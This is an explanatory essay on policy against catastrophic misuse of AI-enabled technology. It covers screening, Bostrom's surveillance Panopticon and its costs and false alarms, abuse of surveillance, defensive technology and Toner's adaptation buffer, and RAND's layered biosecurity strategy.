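The armed forces also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. This rule protects the weapon even when screening misses a dangerous person. If one person in 10,000 would misuse access and managers paired staff at random, the chance that both members of a pair would do so is one in 100 million. Working in pairs offers less protection in biology, because a researcher can take an amount of a pathogen too small for a partner to see and grow more of it elsewhere.

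Bostrom points to two further weaknesses in laboratory screening. Countries don't coordinate their rules, so an applicant can look for a country with more lenient ones. The rules also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, but information and technology are increasingly the greater worry, and people can obtain those without working in a secure laboratory.

Screening programmes can also lapse. The US government used to check people with access to high-risk chemical plants against its terrorist watchlist. According to Legis1, which summarizes a report by Congress's audit office, the checks stopped when their legal authority expired in July 2023, leaving the plants solely responsible for their security. In May 2026 the agency in charge was still exploring whether another legal power could fill the gap.

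### Why screening works best early

As long as only specialists in a few laboratories can use a dangerous technology, their employers know who they are, and screening a few thousand of them is routine. Nobody can screen a person who learns the same skill from an AI model and works at home, because that person never applies for a job or clearance that would prompt a check.

Righetti's estimates of biological risk give a rough idea of how much this matters. In his baseline, biologists make about 70 per cent of the attempts, so a check that stopped half of those would prevent about 35 per cent of the total. In his scenario where AI coaches beginners, total risk rises about sevenfold. He assumes each person also becomes twice as likely to try, but if the number of capable biologists stayed the same, they would still make only about a fifth of the attempts, and the same check would prevent about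 a tenth. It would stop more attempts than before, so the government should keep it, but most of the danger would come from people it didn't cover.

### The argument for watching everyone

If a method as easy as the one in Bostrom's nuclear thought experiment became public, secrecy and controls on materials would come too late, and punishment wouldn't deter everyone. Bostrom argues that the only general protection left would be preventive policing good enough to stop people while they are still preparing. Because this argument depends on ruling out the alternatives, it fails for any weapon against which society has an affordable defence, though he thinks some weapons may never have one.

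Preventive policing would work best against preparations that take a long time, can be observed, and look different from lawful activity. Police would have many chances to detect a team of five working for a year, but only a few hours to detect one person working in a kitchen for an afternoon, and most of what that person does may look like cooking. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could still protect itself against a considerable share of these dangers.

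His High-tech Panopticon illustrates how far this might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station examines the recording and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings.

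Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He also gives the system some protections: it blurs intimate parts of the body, it can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and both software and people monitor the officers. But it leaves no private way to communicate. Encrypting a message wouldn't help, because the cameras would record it on the screen.

A Panopticon in one country wouldn't be enough against a contagious weapon, because a release anywhere could reach everyone. Bostrom thinks that every state would need equally reliable controls, including states whose constitutions guarantee privacy, and that strong global governance might have to make them comply.

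### What the tags would cost

Bostrom says that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price of such a system fell to about $140 per person a year, but he doesn't estimate the price itself. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The following shares of world output assume populations of about 7.8 billion in 2019 and 8.3 billion in 2026.

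| Year | Total cost at $140 each | Share of output at market rates | Share at purchasing power parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1.09 trillion | 1.2% of $88.5 trillion | 0.8% of $140.6 trillion |
| 2026 (projected output) | $1.16 trillion | 0.9% of $126.3 trillion | 0.5% of $222.8 trillion |

When Bostrom published the claim in 2019, it was therefore true at purchasing power parity but slightly wrong at market rates. Market rates are better for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity is better for local officers' wages. The claim now holds on both measures if the price is still $140. If the price has risen by about 30 per cent, roughly in line with American inflation, the cost would again be about 1.2 per cent of output at market rates.

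None of this affects the argument much, since a government that expected to lose cities would pay 1.2 per cent as readily as 0.8. But the burden would be much heavier in poorer countries. Where output is $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system. Bostrom thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, but only if it worked as intended.

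### Eight million false alarms

If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is dangerous, there are 8,000 dangerous people. A detector that flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 7,920 dangerous people, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent ones. Someone it flags would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, even though the detector is far more accurate than any real test of a person's intentions.

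Bostrom mentions that frightened governments might jail anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. A person flagged by this detector would have a much lower chance than that. He also suspects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. This detector would flag about a thousand, so its false-alarm rate would have to be ten times lower to meet even that standard.

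The detector also misses 80 dangerous people. If each could destroy one city, the detector would still prevent nearly all of the damage, but 99 per cent sensitivity would be far too low if any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions. Making the detector more sensitive usually means accepting weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms.

A second check helps a great deal. If human officers examined everyone the software flagged, and made errors at the same rates but independently of it, they would clear all but about 8,000 innocent people and still identify about 7,840 dangerous ones. Roughly half of the remaining suspects would be dangerous. In practice, the errors wouldn't be independent, because a crime novelist who reads about poisons and buys laboratory glass could easily look dangerous to both the software and the officer.

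A false-alarm rate also has to specify a period of time. If the tags wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, there would be 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would trigger one about every three years. About 135,000 full-time officers could spend five minutes on each alarm. It would be much harder to decide what to do about the people whom a five-minute check couldn't clear.

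### Watching an activity instead of a population

Watching fewer people always reduces the number of false alarms, but it lowers the ratio of innocent to dangerous people among those flagged only if the smaller group contains a higher share of dangerous people. The table shows the same detector applied to three groups, with invented figures for the two smaller ones.

| Group | People | Dangerous people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per dangerous one |
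| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 7,920 | 8 million | About 1,000 |
| A profession no more dangerous than average | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Buyers of something attackers need and few others want | 1 million, of whom 100 are dangerous | 99 | 1,000 | About 10 |

Monitoring the profession still has an advantage, since the police can investigate 1,000 people properly. Monitoring the buyers is much better, because the thousands of dangerous people it misses never try to buy the item and can't attack without it. This is why screening DNA orders is more practical than screening the public for bad intentions, although this approach works only where there is a chokepoint.

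Tips from the public can also narrow the search. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Many other people say alarming things and do nothing, so a tip is a reason to look more closely, not proof. But the police can act on a friend's report about one person without recording everybody else. Bostrom himself suggests better systems for whistleblowers as one of several partial measures to start with.

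Milder consequences also make false alarms easier to justify. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of special concern might wear the tags, or that people under weak suspicion might only lose access to the necessary equipment. Wrongly jailing a thousand people is far worse than wrongly stopping them from buying a DNA synthesizer, which is bad for the few who need one.

### Abuse, tyranny and dissent

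The officials who run a surveillance system can use it on anyone. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and used the recordings to try to blackmail him, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files on millions of citizens. A system capable of stopping every bomb plot could also stop all attempts to organize against the government. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. He adds that if a world government enforced it, there might be no rival society left to show that people could live differently.

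People may also censor themselves when nobody intends to punish them. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance, even though reading the articles was legal. Other things may have contributed to the fall, but it is consistent with fear of surveillance, and an online log is much less intrusive than a camera worn around the neck.

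Bostrom states that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against such powers, including these objections. He concludes only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is an additional reason to develop them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. That reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, and not the use of the same cameras against tax evasion or blasphemy.

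Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system could be a mistake. A reliable system would take many years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the system was needed. One option is to build it and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be difficult to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a worse project from being started in a panic.

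That reply is reasonable only if the system remains under careful control for as long as it exists. If the chance that somebody uses it for repression is 1 per cent each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance over 50 years is about 39 per cent. A tyranny that could detect every conspiracy might then last much longer than earlier ones. Anyone who defends the Panopticon by adding up a small yearly risk of catastrophe has to add up its small yearly risk of repression in the same way.

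### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen considers the Panopticon an extreme solution and suspects there are others. He nevertheless asks whether people could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving them at least as free as they are today, with privacy and most scientific research intact. He calls this provably beneficial surveillance, using "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where it applies and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

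He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen. The comparison is limited, because a company can't arrest anyone and a person harmed by secret surveillance may never find out. He doesn't propose these organizations as models, but he thinks it is worth learning why they have done less damage than the Stasi, because the designer of a surveillance system might be able to reproduce the causes.

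Nielsen also thinks existing surveillance systems could be improved. Most have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives. Their builders have usually put the regime's interests first. Few people have tried to design surveillance to benefit the people under it, so he expects some of the worst abuses to be fairly easy to reduce.

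In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel explored how to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. Bostrom's version is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate decision. A dog trained to smell explosives similarly detects a bomb in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. The DNA screening service SecureDNA uses cryptography to compare orders with a list of hazards without exposing a customer's sequence to the service's operators.

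A writer on the blog Practical Ethics defended the possible benefits of mass surveillance but conceded that critics could fairly ask how to obtain them in practice. Cryptography can prevent software from revealing more than its rules allow, but it can't stop a legislature from changing the rules. Dividing control helps only if the parties are independent. If five keyholders must all agree, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance that all five give in is one in 100,000. If one government can coerce all five at once, that chance becomes the probability that the government decides to do so.

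## Defences, and what a delay is worth

A defence makes an attack fail without restricting or watching anyone, so people who could once have done the harm no longer can. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers took over four airliners with knives and other small weapons, partly because crews had learned to cooperate with hijackers. Airlines then fitted locked, reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers became much more willing to fight back. Almost anybody can still buy a knife, but very few people could now use one to take over an airliner and fly it into a building. The doors can also protect an attacker, as in 2015, when the Germanwings co-pilot used one to keep the captain out while he crashed the aircraft.

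In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos treats the number of people capable of mass harm as dependent on the balance between attack and defence. If a defence always defeats an attack, nobody is capable of that attack, however many people know the method. A partial defence lowers the attack's chance of success. Neither kind of defence requires anyone to decide whom to trust, and many defences also work against accidents and natural disease.

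### Why defence may fall behind

Sotos doubts that defence will keep up, mainly because inventing a remedy is only part of the work. Unless most people are already vaccinated, somebody must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop a remedy, test it, make perhaps billions of doses, distribute them and give them to people before the disease takes hold. If each of those seven steps independently had a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time, the chance that all seven would is less than 50 per cent. Governments also have to decide to act, and may decide too late.

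He also points out that each attack may need its own remedy. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilization would be exposed to at least one of them for a million years.

That calculation assumes that a remedy for one attack does nothing against the next. Some defences protect against many threats at once, without anyone having to foresee each one. Clean water protected cities from cholera, typhoid and other diseases before doctors could treat most of them. Google has written more of Android's new code in programming languages that prevent common mistakes in handling memory. By Google's count, the share of Android's security flaws caused by such mistakes fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025.

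Narrow remedies have worked too. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Vaccination eradicated it, but that took almost two centuries, from the first vaccine in 1796 to the World Health Organization's declaration of eradication in 1980. Microsoft needed much less time to fix a flaw in Windows, releasing the fix in March 2017, two months before the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw. Computers with the fix were safe, but WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 others in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, which supports Sotos's point about putting a remedy into use.

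Unlike a natural virus, an attacker can look for gaps in a country's defences. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes work by RAND researchers, who conclude that biology now favours the attacker because one pathogen that gets through could be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and can work openly, but cheaper tools could erode that advantage.

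### Building the defence first

If defence and attack both depend on new technology, the order in which the technologies arrive matters. In 2002 Bostrom used the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A society that did this would have to suppress a dangerous technology only until the protection was ready.

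Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022. They included technologies that make a risky tool safer to use, replace it with something less dangerous, or limit the harm afterwards. For instance, a laboratory doesn't need a dangerous virus if it can answer its question with a harmless stand-in.

It is hard to tell in advance which technologies will be protective. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender. Air filters are a safer choice because they are unlikely to help anyone start an epidemic.

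Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal, d/acc, in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "acc" means acceleration, and the "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralized and democratic. He wants people to develop better ways to clean indoor air, detect outbreaks early, secure software and check information. Part of his reason is political, since people can be safe without a powerful authority to protect them where defence is easy, and he gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. If good defences are possible, building them is the best answer in the debate to the worry that restriction concentrates power.

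Buterin, a prominent advocate of defence, doesn't assume that defences will arrive in time. In January 2025 he suggested making those who use, deploy or develop AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

### Who would pay

Markets supply too little of this protection because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A company that secures its servers also protects everyone attackers would have reached through them. A vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet has no customers.

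Governments can give manufacturers a reason to invest in medicines and vaccines that might never be used by setting aside money to buy them. In 2004 the United States did this through Project BioShield, which provided $5.6 billion over ten years for products against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. But political support is unreliable. The Republic of Agora (2026) notes that every American administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, and that Congress has fully funded none of them. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are the type that manufacturers can redesign fastest.

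Liability or a levy could shift some of the cost to AI developers and software companies, whose products create part of the risk. Neither would raise much from volunteers who maintain free software or from developers in countries without such rules, so public money would still have to cover much of the work.

Some defences are cheap by the standards of national budgets. If a reusable respirator costs $30, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Unlike most access restrictions, respirators would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so buying them could be worthwhile even if deliberate attacks almost never happened.

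### Toner's case for adaptation

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks defence should be the main aim of policy on AI misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

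Toner's argument depends on the difference between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and keeping a particular ability, such as coaching a novice through making a virus, away from everyone. A government can pursue the first goal by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. The second is much harder because the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Toner says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming computer only a couple of years later.

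She compares this with a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first the authorities could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real non-proliferation never required such broad surveillance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that it was still enormously costly, and enforceable only because bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

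Toner calls the time between when a capability first comes into view and when it becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples include helping power grid operators improve their security, building better defensive software with the newest models, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage.

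Toner disagrees with supporters of restriction less than her title suggests. She favours keeping new models private for months or years to lengthen the buffer, and her list of adaptations includes screening DNA orders, which restricts materials instead of models. But she opposes a permanent effort to control models, which would become more intrusive as the models became easier to run.

The strongest objection to relying on a delay is that adequate defences against some harms may not exist before the delay ends. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up attackers more than defenders in biology, because software improves much faster than anyone can build physical defences. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that designed threats could evade disease surveillance and defeat stockpiled treatments. RAND has examined how the United States could keep critical functions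 running after a severe release, and recommends more research into the possible defences, so at least some basic questions remain open.

A workshop at the Center for Global Security Research, part of the Livermore laboratory, was more hopeful. It reported that the technologies for a robust defence are now largely available, but that nobody has yet combined them into a layered system (CGSR, 2026). Even if this is true of detection and known diseases, a country could still be unprepared for a new disease. Toner's argument establishes that permanent control of models is unlikely to work, but not that adaptation will. She concedes that the buffer could be too short, or the adaptations too hard, to prevent catastrophic attacks.

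### Four months to prepare

Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models match a restricted model after about four months. The table compares that delay with how long some defensive work takes.

| Work | Time | Done within four months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer repairs a reported flaw | Up to 90 days under the deadline that Google's Project Zero sets | Yes, if the developer meets the deadline |
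| Organizations install repairs on firewalls and similar equipment | A median of 32 days, but only about 54% fully repaired within the year | Only in part |
| Covid-19 vaccine, from published genetic sequence to first trial dose | About two months | Yes |
| From sequence to first national authorization of a fully tested vaccine | Just under eleven months | No |
| From sequence to two standard doses, or one of a single-dose vaccine, for half the world | About two years | No |

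The figures for installing repairs come from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. The typical installation time plus Project Zero's deadline comes to 122 days, almost exactly the four months available. Browsers and phones that update themselves can be repaired much faster, while a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains may never finish installing repairs. The security company VulnCheck found that about 32 per cent of the flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day they became public. A defender who gets a restricted model first can find such flaws before an attacker does, but has to use the time to repair them as well as to find them.

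For a vaccine the comparison is even less favourable, because the four months usually pass before anyone knows which disease to prepare for. The time is useful for general preparation, such as factories that can switch products, vaccines for whole families of viruses, and stocks of respirators, but work on the specific vaccine begins only after the outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have one ready for authorization within 100 days of a new pathogen being identified. Whether even a vaccine that fast arrives in time depends on simpler defences, such as masks, cleaner air and isolation. If cases doubled every five days, 100 known cases would become about 100 million in 100 days. If the simpler defences lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200.

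The actual warning time can be longer than four months, because Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability. She thought it had already begun for known pathogens in early 2025, when OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. But governments may take even longer to prepare. Screening DNA orders is one of the obvious preparations, and the American policy on it takes full effect only in October 2027, about 32 months after OpenAI's warning.

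### What a month of delay is worth

Restricting a model for a few months has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. In Righetti's scenario where AI coaches beginners, the added risk of an epidemic is about 0.9 percentage points a year, so each month of delay avoids about 0.075 points.

Suppose a defence that would halve this added risk will be ready in three years. Finishing it a month sooner avoids about 0.0375 points, half as much as delaying the model by a month. But a government might be able to finish it a year sooner, avoiding 0.45 points, whereas the model's developer can't hold back competitors for a year. Once the defence is ready, each month of delay avoids only half as much risk as before. Delaying the model therefore helps most while defences are incomplete, and it would not be worthwhile if it made officials feel safe enough to postpone them.

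The same four-month delay can help defenders more in cybersecurity, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. If they find and fix everything the restricted model can find, its open-weight equivalent will be much less dangerous when it is released. They won't find everything, and the next model will find more flaws, so they need a new head start with each model.

Sotos suggests comparing the time needed for a defence with the time until the risk of catastrophe reaches 1 per cent. If 10,000 people have the capability and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the risk reaches 1 per cent in about ten years. If a defence took four years, the risk of catastrophe before it was ready would be about 0.4 per cent. With 180,000 capable people, the risk over the same four years would be about 7 per cent, so work on the defence would have to start long before the number of capable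 people grew that large.

### RAND's four-part strategy

Some defences could realistically take four years to build. RAND (2026) published a strategy in August with nine measures against AI-assisted biological attack, and the hardest of them need more than four years, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The strategy covers only events at least ten times as severe as the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed about seven million people by the confirmed count. It focuses on preventing a release and treats outbreak response mainly as a way to deter attacks.

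The researchers, led by Steph Guerra, considered six types of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual to a state whose science is close to America's. They found that states are hard to block but easier to deter, whereas groups driven by ideology are easier to disrupt but may not respond to threats. The nine measures fall into four parts, each with an evident gap.

| Part | Measures | Who it is most likely to stop | Main gap |
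| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Three, including safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive AI tools | Individuals with little training | Models that people have already downloaded |
| Materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals and small groups without their own supplies | People who already have what they need |
| Detection | Two: monitoring AI use in real time and sharing warning signs | Groups that can get around the barriers | Models that people run privately |
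| Deterrence | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | States and organizations with something to lose | People who don't care about punishment or failure |

The fourth part can deter some people whom punishment can't. An attacker who is willing to die may not want to waste effort on an outbreak that doctors will quickly contain. Harvard's Belfer Center calls this deterrence by resilience. It works only if attackers know about the defences and believe in them, which is doubtful for someone as deluded as Aum Shinrikyo's leader.

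Sharing warning signs may be the most original part of the strategy. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that an attacker might try several AI models, order from different DNA companies and buy equipment elsewhere without looking suspicious to any one of them. Suppose an AI provider, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller share ten million customers, ten of them attackers, and each company flags 80 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Each would flag eight attackers and 100,000 innocent people. If their errors were independent, all three would flag the same five or so attackers and only ten innocent people. In practice, all three might flag a virologist with an unusual project, and pooling the records would reduce every customer's privacy.

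The strategy has other drawbacks. Guerra told Axios that biological data is freely available because biology exists for discovery and saving lives. She would limit access to vetted scientists only for the data most open to misuse. In an interview with RAND, she pointed out that researchers already accept managed access to human genome data. Several of the measures also lose their effect if the United States adopts them alone.

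### When layers fail together

A defence with several barriers can work well even if none of them is very good, as long as an attacker must get past all of them. If four barriers each stop half of the attackers who reach them, only one attacker in sixteen gets through.

This multiplication assumes that attackers who pass one barrier are no more likely than others to pass the next. Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance of passing each barrier, while the rest have a 40 per cent chance. About 15 per cent of all attackers would then get past all four barriers, and most of those would be the skilled ones, who are probably also the most dangerous. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this problem, because each would still stop half of all attackers.

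Barriers can also share a weakness. An AI model that helps someone find dangerous information might also help that person avoid detection. A government scientist like Bruce Ivins starts out inside several barriers. The barriers on a harder route hardly matter if there is an easier one. For example, a thief who steals a pathogen from a laboratory doesn't have to order DNA. And an attacker who fails without getting caught can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-sixteen chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 48 per cent.

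A further barrier therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. Another filter on AI answers would mostly stop people whom the first filter already stops. Cleaner air and quick outbreak detection work the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a stolen sample.
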